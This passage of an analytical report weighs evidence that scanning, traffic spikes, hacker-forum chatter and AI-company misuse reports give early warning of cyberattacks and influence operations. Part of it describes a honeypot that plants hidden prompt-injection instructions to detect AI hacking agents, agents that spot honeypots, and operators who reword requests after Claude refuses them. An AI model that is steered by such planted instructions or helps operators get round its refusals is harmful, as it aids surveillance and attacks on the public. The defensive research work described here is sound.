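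This is also a backward rate, and it is close to 100 per cent because nobody can launch this kind of attack without a list. Many other attacks don't need one. For example, a worm can try its exploit on every address it reaches. The methods also explain part of the difference from the Maryland result. If Krupp and colleagues had looked for scans and attacks from the same address, they would have found almost no connection.

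But the scans gave little advance warning. The researchers traced the 58 per cent of attacks to 286 scanners, and all but six had scanned within a day before or after an attack linked to them. Scanning continued alongside the attacks, partly because the lists go out of date quickly. Identifying the scanners was more useful for finding the attackers. By comparing how many network hops the packets had travelled, the researchers concluded that 34 of the scanners had also launched attacks, which made up about a fifth of all attacks recorded. They passed their findings to Europol and the FBI. They did not report how many other scanners found the decoys but never led to an attack, so the share of scanners that lead to attacks cannot be calculated.

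*How Dangerous Is Internet Scanning?* (Raftopoulos, Glatz and colleagues, 2015) used traffic records and intrusion alerts from a university network to trace what happened after the Sality botnet scanned every ordinary address on the internet in February 2011. About 2 per cent of the scanned addresses on that network replied, and the researchers estimated that attackers later compromised 8 per cent of those, at least 142 machines. That is roughly one break-in for every 600 addresses scanned, or one for every 12 that replied.

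This rate measures how often scanned targets were later attacked. A network manager can use it to decide which machines to check first, but it doesn't show how often operators who scan go on to attack, because all the scans came from one botnet. Sality also left no unscanned addresses for comparison, so other attackers might have compromised some of the 142 machines anyway.

### GreyNoise's spikes

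GreyNoise, the security company that saw possible MOVEit scanning in March 2023, runs sensors around the world and sells warnings based on what they record. In July 2025 it reported much more encouraging results from 216 spikes in hostile traffic since September 2024. A spike was a marked rise in scanning, password guessing or attempted exploitation. A new CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, appeared for the same technology within three weeks of 50 per cent of the spikes and within six weeks of 80 per cent.

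All the spikes in these pairs involved "edge" products, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. GreyNoise (2025) says in its press release that it also looked at other technologies but, after filtering out ambiguous cases, saw the pattern only in products from eight vendors. Most of the activity consisted of attempts to exploit flaws that were already public. GreyNoise suggests two reasons why these attempts might precede the disclosure of a new flaw. Attackers may stumble on a new flaw while trying variations of an old exploit, or they may be listing the machines that run a product so they can return with a better exploit.

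The 80 per cent is the share of spikes followed by the disclosure of a new flaw, which is not the same as an attack. GreyNoise would count a spike as a success even if the vendor's own engineers found the flaw and nobody ever exploited it. The attackers also don't need to have touched that flaw, because any new flaw in the same technology counts.

GreyNoise also seems to have chosen the time window after seeing the pattern. Bob Rudis, its head of data science, said on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.16.25* (2025) that the company kept noticing new disclosures roughly four to six weeks after a rise in activity, and then decided to study this properly. A window chosen to fit past cases needs to be tested on new ones.

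### What chance would produce

Neither GreyNoise's press release nor its summary of the 2025 study compares the 80 per cent with chance. This matters because vendors disclose flaws all the time, so a new one will often follow a spike by coincidence. If disclosures arrive at random at an average of r a year, the probability of at least one in the next w weeks is

1 − exp(−w × r/52)

With 14 disclosures a year, the probability that any given six-week window contains at least one is 1 − exp(−6 × 14/52), or 80 per cent, the same as GreyNoise's result.

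| Disclosures a year | At least one within three weeks | At least one within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 37% |
| 8 | 37% | 60% |
| 14 | 55% | 80% |
| 26 | 78% | 95% |

If a technology had 14 disclosures a year, alarms raised on random days would be followed by a disclosure within six weeks as often as GreyNoise's spikes were, and slightly more often within three weeks. Whether 14 is realistic depends on what counts as the same technology. One firewall model might have only a few disclosures a year, while all of a large vendor's products together might have many dozens. Restricting the result to eight vendors doesn't rule out chance either, because a company that searches many products for spikes that precede disclosures will find the most matches in products whose makers disclose flaws most often.

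Real disclosures aren't completely random. If a vendor publishes its fixes once a month, every six-week window will contain at least one disclosure, whatever attackers are doing. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that GreyNoise's pattern is a coincidence, but it shows that the 80 per cent figure alone isn't evidence of a warning.

GreyNoise's follow-up study, *Ten Days Before Zero*, covers 147.8 million sessions aimed at 18 vendors' products over 103 days, from December 2025 to March 2026. CyberScoop's *Network 'background noise' may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* reports that the study found 104 surges. A surge was a period of several days in which a product attracted more activity than usual, measured by the number of sessions and of addresses. The targeted vendor disclosed a flaw within three weeks of about half of the surges, and within six weeks of nearly two-thirds.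 The three-week result matches the first study's, but the six-week result is well below the first study's 80 per cent.

SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* describes the three-week figure as "36% more than would normally occur by chance". Taken literally, this puts the chance rate at about 37 per cent. About 38 of the roughly 52 surges that came within three weeks of a disclosure would then have done so by chance, leaving only about 14 above that level. If SC Media meant 36 percentage points, the chance rate is only about 14 per cent and the result is much stronger.

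On the literal reading, most of the advantage disappears over six weeks. A 37 per cent chance of a disclosure within three weeks implies about eight disclosures a year and a 60 per cent chance of one within six weeks, compared with the 65 per cent that GreyNoise observed. This assumes that all vendors disclose flaws at the same rate. If some disclose flaws much more often than others, the six-week baseline would be lower and the surges would look more useful.

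GreyNoise offers defenders a head start of 11 days, the median time between a surge and the disclosure that followed. This figure also needs a baseline. If eight disclosures a year occurred at random, the median wait for those that fell within six weeks of a surge would be about 16 days. The observed wait is shorter, which supports GreyNoise's view that activity builds up before a disclosure. But defenders would have had a "head start" of about two weeks even if surges were unrelated to disclosures.

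GreyNoise writes that statistical testing confirmed the pattern, but the tests would have to account for several surges coming before the same disclosure. GreyNoise matched 68 surges to 33 flaws, and eight of those surges came before a single Cisco flaw. The number of independent cases is therefore closer to 33 than to 104.

The Cisco case is still the most persuasive part of the study. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and the eight surges began 39 days before its disclosure and came closer together as the date approached. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the last 18 days the number of addresses fell sharply between surges while the number of sessions grew. GreyNoise interprets this as a move from broad reconnaissance to a few operators focusing on chosen targets. If so, the effort increased without an increase in the number of attackers, and a defender who counted only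 addresses would have thought the threat was shrinking.

Cybersecurity Dive also gives results by type of activity. Disclosures followed 57 per cent of 42 scanning surges and 56 per cent of 18 password-guessing surges, but only 42 per cent of 12 surges in attempts to run code on the target. The last figure represents only five surges, so one or two more followed by disclosures would have removed most of the difference. It is therefore weak evidence that attempts to run code, though nearest to an attack, are a worse warning than the other two.

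Disclosure dates only roughly indicate when attacks begin. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers first used about 29 per cent of 2025's known exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published. Some of those victims would have needed a warning before disclosure. For the other 71 per cent of flaws, the first known attack came later, so even a correct warning might have been weeks early.

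A surge can still justify a small precaution. If it raises the chance of a disclosure in the next three weeks from 37 to 50 per cent, a company might reasonably make sure that someone is available to install an urgent update, though that increase would be a poor reason to take a step as drastic as switching off a firewall.

### Forecasts for two companies

Predicting an attack on a particular company on a particular day is much harder than predicting that a vendor will disclose a flaw. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called CAUSE that tried to forecast such attacks from signals outside the victim's network, such as discussions among hackers.

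One of its systems, described in *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018), collected posts from more than 400 hacker forums and marketplaces. It picked out mentions of known software flaws and looked up which products each flaw affected and which state-backed groups were known to use it. It then used past records to learn rules of the form "if posts mention this product, this company will receive a malicious email exactly three days later, with a probability of 40 to 50 per cent". It kept only the rules that gave an attack a higher probability than usual.

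The researchers tested the warnings against security records from a defence contractor and a financial company, which they call Armstrong and Dexter. The records covered three kinds of attack: malicious emails, visits to malicious websites, and malware on a company computer. A warning counted as correct only if it named the right kind of attack and the right day. For comparison, they ran a program that issued random warnings, in numbers based on how often attacks had happened before.

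Precision is the share of warnings that an attack matched, so it works like a forward rate. Recall is the share of attacks that a warning preceded, which makes it a kind of backward rate. Adding up the published results for each month or week gives these totals:

| Company and period | Source of warnings | Attacks | Warnings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, July–September 2017 | DARKMENTION | 113 | 174 | 24% | 36% |
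| | Random | 113 | 73 | 29% | 19% |
| Dexter, July 2016 | DARKMENTION | 33 | 40 | 35% | 42% |
| | Random | 33 | 18 | 40% | 23% |

DARKMENTION predicted about twice as many attacks as the random program, but it also issued more than twice as many warnings, and each was slightly less likely to be right. Almukaynizi and colleagues emphasise a combined score, the F1, which rose by an average of 45 per cent for Armstrong and 57 per cent for Dexter. The totals suggest that much of this gain came from warning more often. At Armstrong, 133 of the 174 warnings were wrong. The test may slightly understate the system's usefulness, because in real use an analyst could read the posts behind each warning and discard the weak ones.

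The deployed system's warnings came an average of three days before the attacks. But a single malicious email is much smaller than a large operation, and big companies receive such emails regularly. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (2020), which also used Armstrong's records, found that attempted attacks were considerably easier to predict than the rarer and more dangerous ones. The base-rate problem applies here too, because a forecaster has fewer serious attacks to learn from and more opportunities for a false alarm.

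Outside signals did help in some CAUSE experiments. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018) describes EFFECT, another CAUSE system, which forecast attacks on two companies from the companies' past records. Its forecasts improved when the researchers added data from websites.

### Looking for AI agents

None of these sensors can tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent is doing the probing. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, built a sensor to try to tell them apart. They set up decoy servers on ten internet addresses in several countries. The servers offered remote login, and some had tempting names that suggested they belonged to a defence ministry.

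The researchers hid instructions for language models in the text shown to visitors (a technique called prompt injection). One instruction told the visitor to enter a secret command that included the name of the first American president. A simple program would ignore this, but an AI agent might obey. Because a curious person might obey too, the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the instruction and type a reply.

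In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions, eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports a slightly earlier count of seven possible agents and one confirmed agent, from about 7.6 million interactions. All eight had obeyed the hidden instructions, but only the confirmed agent had also passed the speed test. One visitor that obeyed the instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person was typing them.

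By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded a total of 16.6 million interactions, according to its dashboard. The number of possible agents had risen only to 14, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of them. The honeypot found proportionally fewer agents in 2025 than in its first three months, even though AI agents became much better at hacking that year.

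The honeypot may have missed many agents. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, write that developers increasingly train agents to resist prompt injection, so the newest ones are the least likely to reveal themselves. A model that reasons for several seconds before acting would also fail the speed test. Some agents can recognise a honeypot, and Pasquini and colleagues cite one that identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed the usual signs, and in 19 per cent when they did not.

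Reworr and Volkov also acknowledge that their decoys would miss attackers who choose specialised targets. In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Hackers with a target list have no reason to try random login servers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that AI assistance often leaves no trace in a victim's records, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can document.

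Pasquini and colleagues propose honeypots that don't depend on an agent obeying hidden instructions. For example, a decoy might withhold a password until the visitor writes a short explanation of a software change. Models write such text differently, so it can help identify which model is behind an agent. In tests with 15 models, the system identified the correct one about 90 per cent of the time, and the text was still useful for identification when the researchers told agents to hide their identity. These laboratory tests don't show how many agents are active on the internet. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat, and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents.

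### Asking a server which model it runs

Attackers have also been probing AI systems. Some companies and hobbyists who run language models on their own servers leave them open to anyone on the internet. An intruder who finds an open server can use the model for free or steal the owner's passwords for commercial models.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running models. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, all within eleven days from 28 December. They tried more than 73 models with harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, probably to find out which servers would answer without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets, partly because it had seen the same addresses exploiting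 more than 200 known flaws. It attributed a separate campaign in the same data to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so not all such probing is a step towards an attack.

Another company's honeypot suggests that the list was for selling unauthorised access to AI models. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 sessions on the honeypot in 40 days around the same time, and links some of them to silver.inc, a website that sold such access at a discount. The operation tested servers for access and quality, usually two to eight hours after public scanning activity. One of its addresses was also one of the two in the campaign GreyNoise saw, so both companies probably saw the same operation, though a hosting company can rent one address to several customers.

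This is one of the few cases where independent sensors link a probe to its commercial use. It still doesn't count as a pilot, because silver.inc was already in business and was checking its stock. An owner who noticed the scanning had only a few hours to close the server. Cohen and Fogel don't report how many of the servers the operation tested went on sale.

Other honeypots recorded attackers who adapted to what they found. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who asked a server to name its model. Wiz believes they used the answer to decide whether to steal the owner's key, use the model themselves or move on. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on its decoys. Almost 600 of the requests targeted a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different companies' models. They began within five days of the flaw's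 disclosure in April 2026 and progressed over six weeks from simple probes to attempts to run commands on the server. Zenity thinks this was a well-practised routine, though it could also be an attacker learning on live targets. The requests came from eight addresses, so they may also have been the work of several attackers at different stages.

Honeypot operators could get a forward rate by adapting Krupp and colleagues' method. They could give each visitor who probes a decoy model server a different fake password, then count how many of those passwords someone later tries to use or sell. The rate would also account for visitors who never came back.

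## Influence and surveillance operations seen by AI companies while being built

An AI company may see a malicious operation before a platform or a honeypot can, because operators often ask a model to help build it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argues for early detection for this reason. A social media site usually sees an influence operation once its content is circulating, but an AI company may see the operators planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations.

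The kill chain for online operations includes disguising and planning phases that many platforms cannot observe. An AI company can see these phases when someone asks its chatbot to invent a journalist's biography or draft a posting schedule.

The company can sometimes also read what the operators intend, which other investigators have to infer. An operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Three Iranian operators used VPNs to hide their locations but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. If an operator told a model that a campaign would start in one town and expand if it worked, the company would have evidence about as good as the former troll-farm workers' account of the free hot dog, and would have it at the time. None of the cases below contains a statement that plain, though one comes close.

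Anthropic writes that its visibility into an influence operation "ends once it's live". After that, the company relies on open-source research, news reports and data from other companies. An AI company may therefore see an operator write two versions of a message without learning which did better. The platform that carries the messages can see how both did, but may not know that the operator was comparing them.

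### A surveillance product in its "pilot stage"

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-54009 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for actors that abuse AI). It concluded that the work was by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools.

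The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural) and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every answer. The system turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic that resembled government reports, broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives. The operator also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts and thinks the operator was stockpiling them for later use.

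Anthropic said the activity was "in its pilot stage" and that there was no evidence anyone had used the later stages of S2T's surveillance chain against real targets. It knew about those stages from Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists who found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files and wrote about it in February 2023. The brochure described fake accounts that would join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect members' names, and go on to phishing and breaking into devices.

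Good evidence shows that the platform was unfinished, but there is less evidence that it was a pilot. The operator may already have been profiling real people, since that doesn't require contacting them. However, Anthropic doesn't report that the operator checked Claude's answers, changed the method or delivered a briefing to a customer.

The purpose of the synthetic accounts is also uncertain. In the caption to its list of account names, Anthropic says that the operator had put them into a "synthetic training corpus", which normally means artificial data for developing software. The invented supporters and opponents of the regime may therefore have been part of a rehearsal to test whether the system could tell the two apart. The operator could also have planned to use the same personas for both purposes.

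Each request contained only 25 posts, but the profiling could still have been large. An operator who sent 400 requests a day would process 10,000 posts. S2T had also been advertising a similar product for more than three years, so this may have been a new version of something it already sold.

"Pilot stage" here therefore seems to mean an early stage of development, and the case is better classed as preparation. It is still a good example of early detection, because the company recognised the activity and acted before any known deployment. The 2023 leak probably helped, because advertising agencies also sort posts by location, age and opinion, and the brochure gave investigators an idea of what this sorting was for.

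Another case in the same report looks more like a pilot, although Anthropic doesn't call it one. A local Chinese state security bureau used Claude on a small scale to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote up the workflow as a manual for the rest of the bureau. But nothing indicates that the bureau compared results before it decided to expand, and officials also write manuals for routines that nobody has tested. The manual would probably work with other models, so the bureau could still use what it had learned after its accounts were banned.

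### Seventy news sites without an audience

Anthropic also says that it disrupted GTG-54002 "early", meaning before the network had an audience, but the operation was already large. The company traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that seems to have sold influence to anyone who would pay. The agency had set up about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts to comment on the articles. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most drew little visible response, which put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

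The ban was not especially early in calendar time either. The operators registered the web addresses within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and created most of the fake accounts in June and July. On 11 September, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic treats as a sign of coordination. Its report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after those articles. Anthropic may not have noticed the articles until later.

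Anthropic describes no smaller first phase. The agency seems to have gone straight to a large launch, like the Russian operators who copied European newspapers in 2022. A model wrote the agency's articles, so a smaller trial would have saved little labour.

An investigator looking back for signs of a test could still find two candidates. The first is that the operators had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants, which resembles testing two headlines against each other. But they wrote the versions for different audiences, so the responses would not have shown which one was more persuasive. The second candidate is the launch. The network's Congolese page was its most popular in the first weeks, and an operator testing markets might then have concentrated on Congo. Anthropic does describe a heavy focus on that country, but counted only 318 articles about it, less than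 4 per cent of the total. It also suspects that a customer had a stake in the conflict, which would explain the focus without any test.

The network may also have made more progress than its lack of likes and shares suggests. The operators designed the articles to help the sites rank higher in search results, partly by putting three or four internal links in each. Readers may take months to arrive from search engines, and they don't necessarily like or share anything.

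### A thousand accounts warming up

The clearest case of preparation is GTG-84005, an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. Software put each account through a "warm-up" period to make it look like a real person's before the operators used it for influence.

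Platforms have little reason to act on an account that is warming up, because its behaviour is meant to look ordinary. But Anthropic could see the warm-up software and what it was for, because the operators used Claude to build the system. AI companies have their greatest advantage over platforms in cases like this one.

However, preparation and use overlapped. The operators' dashboards already recorded likes and views, in the millions for one senior official, though Anthropic could not verify these figures. Anthropic also saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The operation ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose web address dates from 10 May 2026, and a YouTube channel that had posted a single video. The operation, too, was in Category Two.

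The vendor was also trying to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A vendor seeking a contract may run a small live operation as a sales demonstration, which can also look like a pilot, although its purpose is to impress a customer rather than to test the method. A platform would see a small operation grow suddenly once the customer had paid, and could easily mistake this for a successful test.

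The operators did probe Claude itself. Claude refused some requests, and in one case identified a fabricated dossier as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. After Claude flagged the political weighting in a system for scoring journalists' articles, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and kept it. Takedown reports rarely show operators testing a platform's defences this clearly. An AI company can see such testing better because it has records of both the refused request and the new wording. But ordinary users also rephrase requests after a refusal, and persistence shows that an operator wants the output, not that the operation will grow.

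### "Testing narratives" about data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Operators in the "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The "Tech and Tariffs" cluster produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy, and had links to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI considered the data-centre campaign significant because it showed Chinese operators "testing narratives against AI infrastructure".

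The best evidence of testing is a work report that the data-centre operators prepared with ChatGPT's help. It described a Facebook strategy that combined ordinary posts with paid advertisements, "supported by iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". If the operators did this, they were running true pilots. They also planned to keep backup accounts and to separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. If they succeeded, Facebook would have seen several small, unrelated efforts instead of one series of tests.

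But a work report may describe what the operators did, what they hoped to do or what they thought a client wanted to hear. These operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, so they had a reason to sound methodical. The strategy is for Facebook, but the posts OpenAI reproduces are from X. OpenAI gives no example of the operators comparing two versions or changing their method after a result. Almost any marketing plan also promises to test topics, formats and audiences.

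The campaign attacked OpenAI's own industry, so the company had an interest in presenting it as the start of something larger. In a comment quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, calling it a classic case of a foreign operation "jumping onto the bandwagon". Americans were already worried about electricity prices. Operators who join an existing argument have less need to run a test, because the public has already shown that it cares about the subject.

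OpenAI rated the activity Category One in its discussion of the second cluster. According to the same report, the data-centre posts went up on several platforms, which would put that cluster in Category Two by the scale's definitions even if nobody outside the operation responded.

### Small audiences, and what operators do next

A small audience is poor evidence that an operation is a pilot, because most operations have small audiences. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above a 1 or 2. Suppose that one in five of the operations a company finds is a pilot, and that 95 per cent of pilots and 85 per cent of the others have small audiences. Learning that an operation has a small audience then raises the chance that it is a pilot from 20 per cent to only 22 per cent.

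Following an operation over time makes it easier to tell a trial from a failure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* returns to Stop News, an operation the company first reported in October 2024. In August 2025, its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. An observer in 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether the operation was a trial, but ten months later failure on X was the better explanation. The result was less clear on YouTube, where 50 videos had about 255,000 views, though OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared or cited them.

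Some operators also seem to keep going regardless of the response. OpenAI describes a Chinese operation, which it calls "Nine-emdash Line", that posted many comments on several platforms and got hardly any response except from its own accounts. An X account in the Tech and Tariffs cluster later posted images of the Philippine president that Nine-emdash Line had also used. OpenAI says this overlap isn't enough to connect the two. If the same people ran both, they kept posting cartoons and comments despite almost no response, which suggests they were filling a quota more than looking for something that worked.

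### An institute made of copied articles

Some operations with small audiences are too elaborate to be low-effort tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

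OpenAI found the institute after investigating some AI-written social media posts. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the institute's articles, and little for the website itself. Investigators can therefore find a large operation through its small use of a model, but they won't necessarily find it early. The operators had registered the institute's web address in February 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's report.

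OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. "Small reach" describes the institute, whose posts got few views, better than it describes the Telegram channels the operators also ran, which generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. One operator made logos for a dozen such channels. If all twelve were that size, they had between 120,000 and 240,000 followers in total, though some may be fake or counted more than once.

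OpenAI considered the institute significant because it showed how operators can build assets that "could be scaled over time". But that is true of almost any website with a few followers, and it doesn't show that the operators planned to expand. A better sign of learning is that one operator repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' activity, perhaps to compare the channels' performance. However, the channels dealt with Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States, so a manager who didn't know all the languages would have needed summaries anyway.

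### Two operations found late

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that had already reached real news outlets. According to Johnson, they were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. OpenAI rated a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", as Category Five and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", as Category Four.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and spread forged audio recordings. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, much like the freelancers at PeaceData. Outsiders had been responding to the operation's material for months. Johnson reports that a fact-checking outlet in Ecuador examined one of its false claims in March, and that the Bolivian government denied another in May.

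The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the first known article to July 2025 and the last to October 2026, the month OpenAI exposed the operation.

The Russian case shows why an AI company doesn't always see an operation early. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A company may get an early warning from an operator's plans, but it will find the operation late if it sees only reports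 on completed work.

### Who noticed first

The table compares these operations, along with two others from Anthropic's report that began with outside tips.

| Operation | Known size | Stage when the company acted | Breakout category | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2T profiling platform | Over 255 synthetic accounts | Under construction | Not rated | Unclear |
| French agency's news sites | About 70 sites, over 320 X accounts, 8,913 articles | Publishing for months | Two | Anthropic's own investigations |
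| Malaysian election platform | Over 1,000 X accounts | Partly in use | Two | Anthropic's own detection |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | In full use | Four | Tip from researchers |
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | In use | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Chinese clusters, June 2026 | Unclear | In use | One | Unclear |
| International Burke Institute | A website and about a dozen Telegram channels | In use | Low Three | OpenAI's investigation of AI-written posts |
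| Dark Clark | A research centre with local staff | Fakes already in the news | Five | Unclear |
| Bogus Bylines | Seven invented journalists, nearly 100 articles | In use for over a year | Four for articles, Two for comments | Unclear |

Only the S2T platform was clearly still under construction. The Malaysian platform was partly built and partly in use, and the other operations were already publishing or broadcasting. The companies' argument for early detection is therefore better supported by reasoning than by the cases they have published.

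Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for seven of the nine influence operations it describes. The exceptions are the Kenyan case and the radio operation, which it found after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, researchers who track the Russian mercenary group. The radio operation had the highest rating of the nine, perhaps because outsiders are more likely to notice an operation broadcast on the radio every day.

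An internal lead can also come from sources other than the model. Anthropic found the French agency's account through its wider investigations into influence operations in the region. The coordination Anthropic describes took place on public websites, where anyone monitoring them could have seen it the same day.

### One account, 29 accounts or none

The published cases can't be used to estimate how often small operations grow into large ones. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither company says how many small operations it banned without describing them, or how many of those would have grown. Both have reason to publish cases they caught early or that turned out to be large.

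The companies also depend on what operators write about themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Claims about testing call for the same caution, because someone whose campaign went unnoticed may well describe it to a superior as an experiment.

The number of accounts on a model is a poor guide to the size of an operation. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15, or about 100 batches. If these were spread evenly, each account ran only three or four, and an analyst who looked at the accounts separately would have seen 29 apparent trials. A consultant in Mali used a single account to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million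 SIM cards, according to Anthropic. OpenAI found one ChatGPT account in an operation it reported in February 2026, but documents the operator uploaded indicated hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to CyberScoop.

AI companies can't see what operators do with models that run on the operators' own computers. The operation with one ChatGPT account also used Chinese models locally, and it appears to have gone ahead with a campaign against Japan's prime minister after ChatGPT refused to help. The Malian platform runs entirely on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the consultant's software work but not the surveillance. Operators who want to keep a test secret have an obvious reason to use a local model from the start, so the tests that AI companies see probably come disproportionately from operators who are careless or who think a commercial model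 is worth the risk.

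## AI-assisted intrusions and malware found during testing

Unlike most influence operations, malware gives investigators a program they can take apart. A sample may contain unfinished functions or test messages, which suggest that its author was still working on it. It is harder to tell from the file whether the author had already used the malware on anyone, or ever meant to.

### A crosshair for video games

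In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that seemed to belong to a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. The developer had hidden the malware in a copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws a crosshair on the screen for video game players, and posted the copy to a public code repository. The malware would steal the passwords and login tokens saved in the browser of anyone who ran it. OpenAI named the operation ScopeCreep.

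The developer used each account for one conversation about a single improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another with a temporary email address. As with the Bangladeshi operator's 29 Claude accounts, each account would have looked minor on its own. OpenAI credits its large-scale detection of cyber abuse with finding the accounts, but doesn't explain what connected them. The developer also pasted code and error messages into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the servers that controlled the malware.

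OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted the threat in "what looked like its early stages". The developer was still adding and repairing features, and OpenAI saw no evidence of widespread distribution, but it thought the malware was probably already in use. Some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file to see which antivirus products detect it. The developer had also asked for help with the code that sent an alert for each new victim, and with moving the control server to software suitable for regular use. The server move may mean the developer expected more victims, though it is also a routine step in finishing any online service.

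ScopeCreep was therefore a small live operation that its developer was still improving. It would count as a pilot if the developer was learning from what happened on victims' computers, but the crashes that ChatGPT helped fix could just as well have happened on a test machine.

The company that hosted the repository took it down, and OpenAI says this quick action "may" have reduced the harm. OpenAI doesn't report whether the developer came back. The developer had replaced their account after every conversation and could probably have replaced the repository too.

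### Malware with its main feature switched off

The evidence is stronger that a second tool, PROMPTFLUX, was unfinished, because its main feature didn't work yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in early June 2025, according to the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to rewrite its own code so that antivirus products won't recognise it. Google doesn't explain how it obtained the samples.

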